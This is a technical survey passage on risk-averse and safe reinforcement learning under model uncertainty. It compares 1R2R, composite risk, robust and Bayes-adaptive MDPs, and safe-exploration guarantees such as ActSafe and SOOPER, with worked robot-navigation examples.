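Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, apply risk aversion to the posterior predictive model. Their algorithm, 1R2R, is for offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent has a fixed dataset D and cannot try anything out. It plans with

P̄(s′ | s, a) = ∫ P(s′ | s, a) p(P | D) dP

where p(P | D) is the posterior probability of the dynamics P. In practice an ensemble of neural networks with equal weights stands in for the posterior.

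The algorithm generates simulated experience in short stretches, each starting from a state in the dataset. At every step it does the following:

1. Draw several candidate next states from P̄.
2. Look up the current estimate of each candidate's value.
3. Reweight the candidates according to the risk measure. For CVaR at τ = 0.1, only the worst tenth keep any weight.
4. Draw the next state from the reweighted candidates and store the transition.

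An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains a policy on the stored transitions and the real data. It needs no separate method for handling risk, because the simulated transitions are already pessimistic.

A proposition shows why this covers model uncertainty. Suppose each ensemble member predicts a one-dimensional next state with standard deviation σ_A, the members' means are themselves Gaussian with standard deviation σ_E, and the value of the next state changes linearly with slope K. The value of a randomly drawn next state is then Gaussian with variance K²(σ_A² + σ_E²), and its CVaR is the value at the average prediction minus

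c |K| √(σ_A² + σ_E²)

where c depends only on τ and is about 2.06 at τ = 0.05. If the members disagree, the penalty grows even when each of them is certain.

This penalty depends only on the total variance, so it is the same for an aleatoric variance of 1 and an epistemic variance of 4 as for an aleatoric variance of 5 and no epistemic variance. Because the variances add under the square root, epistemic uncertainty can have little effect on the penalty in a noisy environment. With σ_A = 3, raising σ_E from 0 to 1 increases the penalty by only 5%.

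The assumption that value is linear is a bigger problem for safety, because at the edge of a drop the value changes abruptly over a few centimetres. The algorithm does not need linearity, since it reweights sampled states, but without linearity the formula is a poor guide to how cautious the algorithm will be. Rigter and colleagues also warn that their Gaussian networks do not suit dynamics with several distinct outcomes, such as a foot that either grips or slides.

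They apply the risk measure at every step because applying it to the whole return would require simulating full-length episodes, over which model errors accumulate. They acknowledge that this can make the agent too conservative and that the resulting objective is hard to interpret. They also suggest adjusting the aversion to each source of uncertainty separately, which they think might matter when the estimates of either source are poorly calibrated.

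### Separate caution about outcomes and models

Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *SENTINEL*, had already proposed such a measure, which they call composite risk. It applies one risk measure to the return under each model, then a second risk measure to the resulting numbers across models:

composite risk = ρ_E( ρ_A(Z | θ) )

Here θ is a model, the risk measure ρ_A expresses caution about randomness, and the risk measure ρ_E expresses caution about ignorance. Either measure can be CVaR or a plain average. The paper proves that if both measures are coherent, so is their combination. Coherence is a set of consistency requirements. For example, a strategy that has a lower cost than another in every possible outcome must not count as riskier.

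Composite risk distinguishes a known 5% crash rate from a 5% probability of a defect that makes every run crash, even though the return distribution of a single run is the same in both cases. With CVaR at level 0.05 over outcomes under each model and an average over models, the known crash rate scores −100 and the possible defect scores 4.5. Exchanging the two measures reverses these scores, so a designer can choose which kind of risk to tolerate and which to avoid.

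On the shortcut, the possible combinations at τ = 0.05 give these scores, to compare with 6 for the detour:

| Caution applied to | Uniform prior | Beta(0.1, 9.9) prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (average over everything) | 5 | 9.6 |
| The return under the averaged model | −90 | 2.7 |
| Outcomes only | −58 | 3.2 |
| Models only | −9 | 5.6 |
| Outcomes and models (composite CVaR) | −100 | −67 |

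Earlier methods added an aleatoric term to an epistemic term. Eriksson and colleagues prove that, under their definitions, this sum is equivalent to averaging over models (the "outcomes only" case in the table), so it underestimates the effect of uncertainty about the model. In their tests on mixtures of 100 Gaussian distributions, the sum underestimated the risk of the whole mixture, while the composite CVaR was closer, especially at low τ.

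The shortcut agrees with this for the uniform prior, where the composite score of −100 is closer to −90 than −58 is. For the other prior, the composite score is much further away, at −67 compared with 2.7. This is because composite CVaR can multiply a model's probability by 20 and then an outcome's probability under that model by another 20, for a total factor of 400. To get a total factor of 20, a designer would have to set both levels to about 0.22.

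The main drawbacks are having to choose a second risk level and needing a separate return distribution for each model. The SENTINEL algorithm gets these distributions by training several distributional learners, each on a resample of the data. Resampling 20 runs without a crash cannot produce a crash, so the scores in the table come from the Beta posterior instead.

### A risk measure over transition models

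An agent may accept ordinary randomness and still want protection against wrong dynamics. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply a risk measure ρ to the models alone. Let μ(s, a) be a probability distribution over the possible dynamics at a state and action. The value then satisfies

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ ρ( E_P[ Q(s′, a′) ] ), with P drawn from μ(s, a)

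The expectation inside the brackets averages over next states and actions under one model, and ρ then gives more weight to the models for which that average is low.

They prove that this is equivalent to a robust problem:

maximise over π the minimum, over β in a set B, of E( J(π, P) ), with P drawn from β

The set B contains the distributions over models that an adversary can reach by reweighting μ, within limits set by ρ. If ρ is CVaR, the adversary can multiply any model's probability by up to 1/τ. This is the dual form of CVaR given earlier, applied to models instead of outcomes. For the shortcut with the uniform prior and τ = 0.05, the adversary puts all its weight on crash probabilities above 13%. These average 17%, so the score is −9.

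Reweighting models instead of outcomes removes the problem of the fitted crash rate of 0, as long as μ includes models in which crashes happen. But the agent is still neutral to randomness. If the crash probability were known to be exactly 3%, the agent would take the shortcut because its mean return is 6.7.

This approach is practical because the agent never has to compute a worst-case model. For the measures that Queeney and Benosman use, ρ is a weighted average of quantiles, with weights fixed in advance. The method also needs data from only one training environment, but someone has to specify μ. The paper uses μ to represent differences between training and deployment that more training data would not remove, so μ reflects a judgement about deployment and does not narrow as the agent learns. The equivalence with a robust problem guarantees good performance against reweightings of μ, but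 gives no guarantee for models that μ leaves out.

### The worst model in a set

Robust Markov decision processes dispense with probabilities over models. The designer specifies an uncertainty set U(s, a) of possible next-state distributions for each state and action, and the agent maximises its expected return under the worst of them. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give the robust Bellman equation:

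Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) V(s′)

where V(s′) is the value of the best action in s′. Starting from any guess and applying the equation repeatedly brings the answer closer by at least a factor γ each time, as in ordinary planning.

The set usually contains every distribution within some distance σ of a nominal P₀. If the distance is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, the adversary's best move is to take probability σ away from the best next states and give it to the worst one. An agent does not have to search over whole distributions to compute this. The minimum equals

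max over α of Σ P₀(s′) min(V(s′), α) − σ(α − V_min)

where V_min is the lowest value of any state, so a search over the single number α is enough.

The worst-case return on the shortcut is 10 − 110σ, even though the nominal crash probability is 0. Unlike CVaR under the fitted model, a total-variation set can include an outcome that never appeared in the data, if the designer lists it as a possible state.

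A set with the same radius everywhere still fails here. If the adversary can also cause a crash on the detour, the detour's worst-case return is 6 − 106σ. This is lower than the shortcut's 10 − 110σ for every σ below 1, so the robot takes the shortcut at any such radius. The set has to reflect how much the agent knows about each action. Suppose the robot has also driven the detour 2,000 times without a crash. At the 95% confidence level, the detour's crash rate is at most 0.15%, compared with 14% for the shortcut. With these bounds as the radii, the worst-case return is 5.8 for the detour and −5.3 for the shortcut, so the robot takes the detour.

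Many theoretical results do not cover outcomes that the nominal model wrongly treats as impossible. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, study an agent that learns a robust policy only by interacting with the nominal environment. They assume that no model in the uncertainty set gives positive probability to a next state that is impossible under the nominal dynamics. Sets based on the χ²-divergence or the Kullback–Leibler divergence satisfy this automatically. Without the assumption, they note, the number of samples needed can grow exponentially, because the agent would have to know how to act in states that matter under the worst model but that it cannot reach in the environment where it learns.

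If the agent can instead ask a simulator for a next state from any state and action, robustness need not require more data. For S states, A actions and a desired accuracy ε, Chi and colleagues report that with total variation the required number of samples is of order

SA / ( (1 − γ)² max(1 − γ, σ) ε² )

apart from logarithmic factors. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs SA/((1 − γ)³ ε²). With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, the robust problem needs about ten times fewer samples. This is less surprising than it sounds, because an adversary that can send the agent to the worst state with probability σ at every step makes the distant future matter less. The result does not extend to every set. With χ²-divergence, the robust problem can be much harder than the ordinary one.

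### When every state has its own worst case

The robust Bellman equation chooses a worst case separately for each state and action. This is valid only if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that knowing the true dynamics at one state and action would reveal nothing about the dynamics at another. Queeney and Benosman make the same assumption about μ.

Real uncertainty is rarely rectangular. Suppose a delivery has two legs, and either a north wind or a south wind blows all day, but the agent does not know which. A north wind adds a penalty of 10 on the outward leg and none on the return, and a south wind does the reverse. The total penalty is 10 either way. A rectangular set also allows a north wind on the way out and a south wind on the way back, so the agent computes a worst case of 20 and takes a sheltered route with a penalty of 15, even though the original route's penalty is always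 10.

Dropping the assumption makes planning hard. In an ordinary decision process, the agent can work backwards, finding the best action and value for each later state and using those values to choose earlier actions. With one unknown wind, the return leg has no single worst-case value that fits every earlier choice, because the worst wind for the whole trip also depends on the outward leg. Changing the action in one place can change which model is worst, and therefore the best action everywhere else. Rigter describes a compromise that represents the uncertainty as a finite list of complete models. The list captures these dependencies, but it rules out ordinary dynamic programming and planning takes far more computation. Another compromise keeps separate worst cases but limits how many times the dynamics can deviate from their nominal values.

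Changing the objective can also reduce conservatism. Minimax regret compares a policy's return under each model with the best return possible under that model, and minimises the largest shortfall. Suppose the shortcut's crash probability is between 0 and 5%. The shortcut's worst-case return is 4.5, so a robust agent takes the detour. But the shortcut returns at most 1.5 less than the detour, when the crash probability is 5%, while the detour returns up to 4 less than the shortcut, when the probability is 0. An agent that minimises regret between the two routes therefore takes the shortcut. Regret treats a missed gain the same as an equal loss, so it is a questionable objective when the loss is an injury.

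### Belief as part of the state

None of the methods so far plans for what the agent will learn. A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process does so by adding the history h of everything observed to the state. The next state has probability

P⁺(s′ | s, h, a) = ∫ P(s′ | s, a) p(P | h) dP

The integral averages over the posterior, as 1R2R does. 1R2R keeps the posterior fixed at p(P | D), but here every simulated observation updates it, so an action can be worth taking because of what it will reveal about the dynamics.

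Suppose that the robot on the shortcut starts from the uniform prior, has several trips ahead of it and can continue after a crash. If it plans one trip at a time, it takes the detour, because the shortcut's mean return is 5 and the detour's is 6. It then learns nothing more about the shortcut, so it takes the detour on every later trip too. But six more clean runs on the shortcut would reduce the posterior crash probability to 1/28 and raise the mean return to 6.1. A Bayes-adaptive planner takes this possibility into account, and can consider using the shortcut until the first crash and the detour from then on. This plan is slightly worse than always taking the detour if there are 14 trips ahead, but slightly better if there are 15.

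The planner calculates the value of information correctly, but its plan is still unsafe. Under the planner's own beliefs, the plan for 15 trips has a 42% chance of a crash. With the true crash probability of 10% per trip, the chance is 79%. A Bayes-optimal agent explores whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, so with enough trips ahead it will accept a large probability of an accident.

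Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, therefore optimise the CVaR of the total return in this enlarged process. They show what the adversary can do. It multiplies the prior probability of a model by a factor δ and the probabilities of the transitions within that model by factors ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on, subject to

δ × ξ₁ × ξ₂ × … × ξ_H ≤ 1/τ

along every possible history of H steps. At τ = 0.05, it could make a bad model five times as likely and a bad transition within it four times as likely. Ignorance and bad luck draw on a single allowance of 20, whereas composite CVaR has a separate allowance for each.

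Over the 15 trips, the plan of trying the shortcut has a CVaR of about −16 at τ = 0.05, because in the worst 5% of cases the agent crashes on the first or second trip. Always taking the detour gives 90. With more trips, the plan's CVaR stays about 106 below that of taking only detours. The agent therefore never tries the shortcut, so it avoids the danger but also never learns how safe the shortcut is.

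The main drawback of Bayes-adaptive planning is the amount of computation it needs. The number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, and Rigter notes that exact methods work only for the smallest problems. Some approximate planners draw one model from the current belief at the start of each simulated episode and use it for the whole episode. Others train a neural network to approximate the belief. With CVaR, the problem becomes a game in which the state also includes the adversary's remaining allowance, and the adversary can choose from a continuous range of moves. Rigter and colleagues search this game by sampling the more promising branches.

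Their game extends the running risk level of Chow and colleagues to unknown dynamics. Hau and colleagues' objection to that construction applies here too, so the policy that looks best in the game may not have the best CVaR.

### Errors that persist

The five formulations also differ in whether an unknown quantity keeps its value during an episode. Suppose a robot drifts sideways by 1 cm at every step, always in the same direction, because one wheel is slightly larger than the other. It does not know which wheel is larger and considers both equally likely. A wall stands 30 cm to its left. If the robot does not correct its course, it has a 50% chance of reaching the wall within 100 steps, because it gets there only if the drift is to the left.

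A planner that draws the direction again at every step makes the same mistake as with the slippery patches of floor. Each single-step prediction is still correct, but over 100 steps most of the movements cancel. The standard deviation of the final position is then 10 cm instead of 100 cm, and the planner calculates a probability of about 0.3% of reaching the wall.

| Calculation | Direction of drift | Chance of reaching the wall |
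| --- | --- | --- |
| Averaged model, no risk aversion | redrawn at every step | 0.3% |
| Averaged model with CVaR at every step (1R2R) | left at every step | 100% |
| CVaR over models at every step (Queeney and Benosman) | left at every step | 100% |
| Robust Bellman equation | left at every step | 100% |
| Composite risk | fixed within each model | 100% in one model, 0% in the other |
| Bayes-adaptive planning | fixed and learnable | 50% if the robot cannot steer |

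1R2R and the method of Queeney and Benosman both redraw the dynamics at every step. The table assumes that they use CVaR with τ at 0.5 or below, which lets the adversary give all the probability to a left drift at every step. This caution more than offsets the effect of redrawing, but at τ = 0.9 it is too weak, because the adversary can raise the probability of a left drift only to 56% per step and the calculated chance of reaching the wall stays below 5%. Applying CVaR to the whole return at τ = 0.05 does not fix the averaged model either, because multiplying 0.3% by 20 gives only about 5%.

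The robust Bellman equation lets the adversary choose the drift direction again at each state, rather than drawing it at random, so the adversary can choose left every time. A rectangular set therefore covers both steady errors and errors that reverse whenever reversing does the most harm. For example, if the robot had walls on both sides and turned round halfway, the adversary could reverse the drift when the robot turned.

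Composite risk keeps one model throughout, because it computes a return distribution for each model before comparing them. An average over the two models then gives the correct 50%, and CVaR over models at 0.5 or below concentrates on the left drift. Bayes-adaptive planning also keeps one model. The first step reveals which way the robot drifts, so a robot that can steer corrects its course long before it reaches the wall. The planner accounts for this correction in advance, so it does not have to avoid the corridor.

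This favours Bayes-adaptive planning for errors such as a worn wheel or a wrong payload, which persist and can be detected early. Redrawing is correct for gusts of wind, which are new at every step. The designer has to know which kind of error to expect, and accurate one-step predictions do not contain that information.

### Constraints with two worst cases

Adding a safety budget to a robust decision process gives a robust constrained Markov decision process:

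maximise over π the minimum over P of J(π, P), subject to the maximum over P of C(π, P) ≤ d

with P ranging over the uncertainty set in both places. The model that gives the lowest return need not be the one that gives the highest cost. On a floor with too much grip, a delivery robot is slow but hits nothing. On a slippery floor it is fast and sometimes collides.

This undermines the usual method of optimising r − λc and adjusting λ. Suppose that some policy has these results, with a budget of d = 0.01:

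| Floor | Expected return | Expected cost | Return minus 100 × cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High grip | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Slippery | 10 | 0.03 | 7 |

If an algorithm applies the robust Bellman equation to the combined reward with λ = 100, the worst model is the high-grip floor. The cost there is 0, which is within the budget, so the algorithm lowers λ. The same policy exceeds its budget threefold on the slippery floor, but the calculation never uses that cost. The slippery floor would become the worst case only if λ were above about 267, and the algorithm is moving λ away from that value.

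Queeney and Benosman's method computes the worst cases for return and cost separately. It learns one value function for reward and another for cost, each with its own emphasis on bad models. Their equivalence theorem has two sets of distributions over models, one in the objective and one in the constraint. The policy is therefore optimized against two worst-case environments that may not be able to exist at the same time. If the true environment is in the set of possible environments, the policy's return will be at least the worst-case return and its cost at most the worst-case cost, so the guarantee holds, but it may be looser than necessary.

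Averaging the models can also make a constraint too weak, because a small probability that a route is dangerous may raise the average cost only slightly. With the Beta(0.1, 9.9) prior, the expected cost of the shortcut under the posterior predictive model is 1/300, or 0.0033, which satisfies a budget of 0.01. Under CVaR over models at τ = 0.05, it is 0.04, which exceeds the budget, as does the true cost of 0.1.

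A stricter constraint may rule out every policy, or every policy except standing still. It can also prevent the agent from collecting the evidence needed to relax it. For example, a robot needs 299 runs without a crash to conclude with 95% confidence that the shortcut's crash rate is below 1%. A constraint that requires this much confidence would forbid the shortcut after 20 such runs, so the robot could not collect the other 279.

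## Proofs of safety during learning and what they assume

A constraint strict enough to keep a robot off a shortcut that might be dangerous can also stop it from learning whether the shortcut is safe. Several groups have still proved that an agent can try new behaviour while keeping its expected cost below a set limit in every episode. Each proof assumes the agent already knows something before it acts, and this knowledge is often the hardest requirement to meet on a real machine.

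### Why the agent has to know something first

No algorithm can certify that a robot's first action is safe if nothing is known about the environment. For any action, there is a possible environment in which that action destroys the robot, and no observation has ruled this environment out. This applies even to doing nothing, since a drone that stops its rotors falls. If similar actions can have completely different outcomes, collecting data does not help much, because a thousand safe trials of one action give no information about a different one. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) accordingly calls safe exploration without assumptions an ill-posed problem.

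Safety during learning can be proved if the agent has a safe starting policy and a limit on how quickly outcomes can change. Suppose a robot starts braking 1 m from a wall. It knows that it stops within 0.5 m from 1 m/s, and that each extra 1 m/s adds at most 2 m to the stopping distance. Every speed up to 1.25 m/s is then safe. The robot tries 1.25 m/s, stops in 0.78 m, and can conclude that speeds up to 1.36 m/s are safe. By repeating this, it gets closer to the highest safe speed without hitting the wall. But if an extra 1 m/s could actually add 4 m, the robot might crash in the trial at 1.25 m/s.

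### Planning against sampled models

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to whole policies. They assume that the environment follows

sₜ₊₁ = f*(sₜ, aₜ) + wₜ

where f* is a fixed, unknown function and w is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_w in each of the state's D dimensions. An episode lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and c_max. C(π, f) is the expected total cost of policy π under dynamics f, and the budget is d.

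The designer supplies a prior model (for example, from a simulator), a kernel, and a number B. B bounds the norm of the prior model's error, f* minus the model, in the kernel's function space, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The norm is larger for errors that are large or change abruptly. For two inputs with correlation 0.9 and a prior variance of 1, an error of 1 at both inputs requires a norm of at least 1.03, while an error of 1 at one input and −1 at the other requires at least 4.5.

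The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Before learning starts, draw M complete dynamics functions from the Gaussian-process prior.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to all the data so far. This gives a mean prediction μₙ and a standard deviation σₙ for every input, and confidence bounds μₙ ± βₙσₙ.
3. Clip each sampled function wherever it leaves the confidence bounds.
4. Find the policy with the highest expected return under μₙ, subject to two constraints. Its expected cost must be at most d − κ under every one of the M sampled functions, where κ is a safety margin. The model's uncertainty, summed along the predicted trajectory, must reach a set minimum.
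5. Run this policy for one episode, add the data and go back to step 2. If no policy satisfies both constraints, stop, drop the minimum on uncertainty and return the best policy that remains.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the true dynamics stay within the confidence bounds in every dimension, at every input and in every episode, if

βₙ = B + √( 2(γ + 1 + ln(D/δ)) )

Here γ is the maximum information gain, which measures how much the best possible set of observations of that size could reduce uncertainty. With B = 1, D = 4, δ = 0.05 and an illustrative γ of 10, βₙ is about 6.5. These bounds are wider than an ordinary 95% interval, which extends 2 standard deviations either way, because they have to cover all predictions at once rather than just one.

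Ideally, the agent would compute a policy's cost under the worst function within the bounds. This is intractable, so the agent uses the M samples instead of every function within the bounds. Clipping keeps the samples' predictions within the current bounds. For example, if the bounds at some input are 1.9 and 2.3, a sample that predicts 3.5 is changed to predict 2.3. As long as the true value lies within the bounds, any prediction that clipping changes ends up closer to it.

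The minimum on uncertainty replaces the usual exploration bonus, an extra reward for visiting uncertain states. The bonus needs careful tuning, or the agent may explore too much or too little. The minimum has no effect when the highest-return policy is already informative enough.

### Safe in every episode, near-optimal within reach

The safety theorem needs Gaussian noise, a correct B and a safe start. The safe start is a policy whose expected cost is at most d − Δ under every model that the prior bounds allow, where Δ is the slack. Then

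Probability( C(πₙ, f*) ≤ d for every episode n ) ≥ 1 − 2δ

and this also covers the final policy.

The proof needs only one of the M samples to be close to the truth. Suppose one is within ζ of it in every dimension and at every input. For any state and action, the two predictions of the next state are then at most ζ√D apart. The noise blurs this difference. Since the cost still to come is between 0 and T c_max, its expectation can differ between the two models by at most T c_max ζ√D/σ_w. Adding this up over T steps gives the margin

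κ = ζ √D T² c_max / σ_w

The policy's expected cost is at most d − κ under the close sample, so it is at most (d − κ) + κ = d under the true dynamics. Which sample is close is unknown, so the agent enforces the tightened budget on all of them.

One δ covers the chance that the true values fall outside the confidence bounds, and the other covers the chance that no sample is close. With δ = 0.05, the guarantee holds for the whole run with probability at least 90%.

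The second theorem concerns reward. It limits the number of episodes to the smallest n that satisfies

n ≥ K γ³/ε²

where K depends on the problem and γ is the information gain for the nT observations made by then. When the algorithm stops, its policy π̂ satisfies

J(π, f*) − J(π̂, f*) ≤ ε

for every policy π in a certain set. To belong to this set, a policy must be connected to the safe start by a continuous path of policies, all of which keep their true expected cost below the budget by a margin slightly larger than ε + κ.

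This condition can exclude the best policy. Suppose a robot is stable when it walks and when it runs but falls at speeds in between, and its policy can vary only its speed. If it starts by walking, the theorem compares its final policy only with other ways of walking. Running may be much faster, but the robot cannot go from walking to running through small changes that are all safe.

### What the guarantee costs

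The margin κ has to be smaller than the slack Δ, or the algorithm might reject even the safe starting policy. This limits how far the close sample may be from the truth:

ζ < σ_w Δ / (√D T² c_max)

With 4 state dimensions, a horizon of 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step, noise of 0.1 and a slack of 5, the limit is 0.5/20,000 = 0.000025. If the state is measured in metres, some sampled model has to match the true dynamics to within 25 micrometres everywhere, even though the noise is 10 cm. A stricter budget of 0.01, as on the shortcut, caps the slack at 0.01 and lowers the limit to at most 0.00000005.

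Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, derived the number of samples that this takes. Let e^(−φ) be the probability that a random function from the Gaussian process, centred on zero, stays within ζ of zero everywhere. The number φ is called the small-ball exponent. In the version that Vignola and colleagues use, a sampled model is close to the truth in all D dimensions with probability at least

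q = exp( −D (B²/2 + φ) )

The term B²/2 accounts for the distance between the truth and the prior model. All M samples miss with probability at most (1 − q)ᴹ, so the chance of a miss is at most δ if

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − q)

For δ = 0.05 and illustrative values of φ, this gives:

| State dimensions D | Error bound B | Small-ball exponent φ | Samples needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | about 1,200 |
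| 20 | 1 | 1 | about 3 × 10¹³ |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | about 10¹⁰ |
| 4 | 1 | 10 | about 5 × 10¹⁸ |

An exponent of 1 is optimistic, because φ grows as ζ shrinks. For the squared-exponential kernel, a common choice for very smooth functions, Prajapat and colleagues give an upper limit on φ proportional to (ln 1/ζ)^(1 + k), where k is the total number of state and action dimensions. With ζ = 0.000025 and k = 5, this expression is about 1.4 million. The constant of proportionality depends on the kernel, and the exponent φ may be well below the limit. But if the constant were 1 and φ were near the limit, the number of samples would have about 2.5 million digits.

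Vignola and colleagues call the bound a conservative worst case for a very general class of problems, and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice. They use 30 with Gaussian processes and 5 with neural networks. They chose 30 to match the amount of computation an earlier algorithm needs, and did not derive it from the formula. With the values in the table's first row, 30 samples guarantee only a 7% chance that one of them is close to the truth.

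So few samples could plausibly be enough because only one of them has to give the policy in question a cost at least as high as its true cost, even if no sample matches the true dynamics everywhere. If the true dynamics were one more random draw from the same distribution, the chance that they gave a policy a higher cost than all 30 samples did would be at most 1 in 31, or about 3%. But the theorem does not need the true dynamics to be a typical draw, as this argument does. The argument also applies to a policy chosen before the samples are drawn, whereas the algorithm searches for policies that have low cost under those samples.

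### Two other routes to a guarantee

ActSafe, an earlier algorithm, computes pessimism directly. A policy's pessimistic cost is its highest expected cost under any model within the confidence bounds. The agent starts with a set of safe policies and adds a new one if it is close enough to a policy π′ already in the set:

pessimistic cost of π′ + distance between the two policies ≤ d

The distance between two policies is an upper limit on how much their costs can differ. With the same horizon, cost and noise as before, and dynamics that change by at most 1 unit per unit of action, two policies whose actions differ by 0.00005 at every step are a distance of 5 apart, so each addition to the safe set can be tiny.

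ActSafe first explores for a fixed number of episodes, choosing the most informative safe policy and ignoring reward, and then maximises reward. As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every episode stays within the expected budget and the final policy is within ε of the best one that the safe set can reach in a given number of expansions. The number of episodes needed grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the horizon. They acknowledge that the exact algorithm is difficult to implement for continuous states and actions, so their practical version replaces the confidence set with a small ensemble and approximates the search for the worst case.

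Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, avoid that search. Their algorithm, SOOPER, keeps a cautious prior policy as a fallback. For each action that the new policy proposes, it estimates what the rest of the episode would cost if the prior policy took over afterwards. The estimate uses the mean model, with a penalty added at each step in proportion to the model's uncertainty. The agent takes the proposed action only if

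cost so far + γᵗ × pessimistic cost from here on < d

where γ is now the discount factor. Otherwise the prior policy acts. Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 4 and γᵗ is 0.9. A pessimistic future cost of 6 gives 4 + 5.4 = 9.4, so the agent goes ahead. A future cost of 7 gives 10.3, and the prior policy acts.

The agent trains in its learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the fallback would take over. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the return that the prior policy would still collect. This encourages it to avoid the fallback when it can safely do better. A bonus for uncertainty drives exploration.

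The proof requires a very large penalty on model uncertainty. With γ = 0.99, 4 dimensions, noise of 0.1, a maximum cost of 1 and a confidence factor of 6.5, the penalty's weight is about 19,000. An average uncertainty of 0.0001 would add about 190 to the predicted cost, although the true cost of any policy is at most 100. The prior policy would therefore choose almost all the actions until the model was extremely accurate.

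SOOPER's guarantee on reward covers the learning period as well as the final policy. Over N episodes, the total shortfall in reward relative to the optimal policy grows no faster than √N, apart from a factor that depends on the information gain. The average shortfall per episode therefore tends to zero if the information gain grows slowly enough. ActSafe's theorem, by contrast, doesn't limit how poor returns can be during the exploration phase.

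| | Vignola and colleagues | ActSafe | SOOPER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe start | a policy with slack under every model in the prior bounds | a set of policies within the budget | a fallback policy that is safe under every initial model |
| Pessimism | tightened budget on every sampled model | worst model within the bounds | penalty for uncertainty |
| Exploration | minimum total uncertainty | separate phase without reward | bonus added to reward |
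| Probability of safety in all episodes | at least 1 − 2δ | at least 1 − δ | at least 1 − δ |
| Comparison for reward | best policy connected to the start | best policy the safe set can reach | optimal policy |

SOOPER's performance can be compared with the true optimum because the method assumes more about its prior policy. From every state, the prior policy's expected future cost must be no higher than the optimal policy's. An agent can then follow the optimal policy for any number of steps and switch to the prior policy without raising the expected cost, which lets it move safely from the old behaviour to the new. In the walking robot example, the prior policy would have to slow the robot down safely from a run, even if it had only ever been used for walking.

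### Smoothness and noise

The smoothness bound B is difficult to justify because data cannot confirm it. The true dynamics may contain a narrow spike between two observations, such as a small patch of ice, that does not affect either observation. The theorems no longer apply if B is too small, but if it is too large, the algorithm needs many more samples and the starting policy has to be safe under larger errors. With a prior variance of 1, B = 3 allows the prior model to be wrong by up to 3 units at any input, compared with 1 unit for B = 1.

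When the dynamics jump abruptly, as when a foot hits the floor, no value of B is large enough, because a continuous kernel's function space contains only continuous functions. Zhou and colleagues add that kernels are hard to choose in practice and that Gaussian-process regression is not robust when the noise distribution is inaccurate.

Assuming Gaussian noise can add a lot of information. Suppose a crash on the shortcut means sliding over a ledge, and the robot's sideways position varies from run to run with Gaussian noise of known size. In its 20 clean runs, its average position was 1.28 standard deviations from the ledge. The standard error of this average is 1/√20 ≈ 0.22, so at the 95% confidence level the true mean is between 0.84 and 1.72 standard deviations away. The crash probability is then between 4% and 20%, which is above the 3.6% at which the shortcut stops being worthwhile.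 Counting crashes alone could not exclude a probability of 0, because it ignores how close the robot came to the ledge.

But if the crashes happen because a wheel locks on one run in ten, the robot may have stayed far from the ledge on every clean run, and the same calculation would then give a crash probability close to zero. A wheel that occasionally locks does not fit the assumption of a fixed function plus Gaussian noise, so none of the three safety theorems covers it.

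Vignola and colleagues note that their theory could extend to other noise with similarly thin tails if the dynamics, costs and policies had known limits on their rate of change. The number of episodes would then grow exponentially with the horizon. For example, a small error that grew by 10% at each step would be almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

These theorems do handle persistent errors, which the averaged models discussed earlier do not. Each sampled function stays the same throughout an episode, so if a worn wheel always pulls a robot to the left, the robot also drifts steadily in the samples that include this fault. A wind that blows from a different direction each day is harder to handle, because it is neither a fixed function of the measured state nor fresh noise at every step.

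The theorems apply even less directly when the model is a neural network. Vignola and colleagues present their neural version as an empirical heuristic that their guarantees do not cover. The theorems for ActSafe and SOOPER could in principle use any model whose uncertainty bounds contain the true dynamics, but each ensemble must be shown to meet that condition.

### The safe start and the resets

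The starting policy must be safe under every model that the prior knowledge allows, and there are more such models when the designer knows less. Many robots can stand still as a starting policy, but a car at speed or a drone in the air has no harmless default action.

In practice, the starting policy or the first model often comes from a simulator or from existing data. For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues let the agent gather 200,000 steps of data before they require it to be safe. In simulated tests of their neural version, Vignola and colleagues begin with data from a policy that may have been unsafe. This is reasonable if the early data come from a simulator or a supervised test area, but the most dangerous part of learning can take place before the period that the guarantee is meant to cover.

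All three algorithms also learn in episodes. After each one, the system returns to a starting state, so someone has to pick up a robot that has fallen over or drive a car back to the start. The theorems do not apply to a machine that has to learn in one continuous run, where nothing resets the effects of its earlier actions. Both Vignola et al. and Wendl et al. leave learning without resets to future work.

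### Expected cost or safety at every step

Even if every assumption holds, the three theorems limit only the expected cost of an episode. Vignola and colleagues stress that a single episode may cost more than d. The probability 1 − 2δ is that of the expected cost staying within budget throughout learning, not of every episode doing so. SOOPER's switching rule counts the costs already incurred, so it can respond to bad luck within an episode, but its theorem also limits only the expected cost.

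Bounding the expected cost of each episode is a weak notion of safety. Suppose an agent has one policy that never incurs a cost, the budget is 5, and an episode can cost at most 100. Before each episode, the agent could choose an unknown policy with probability 5% and the safe one otherwise. The expected cost would be at most 5 whatever the unknown policy does, so the agent would meet the constraint in every episode without any model of its environment. None of the three algorithms works this way, but the constraint they guarantee would allow it.

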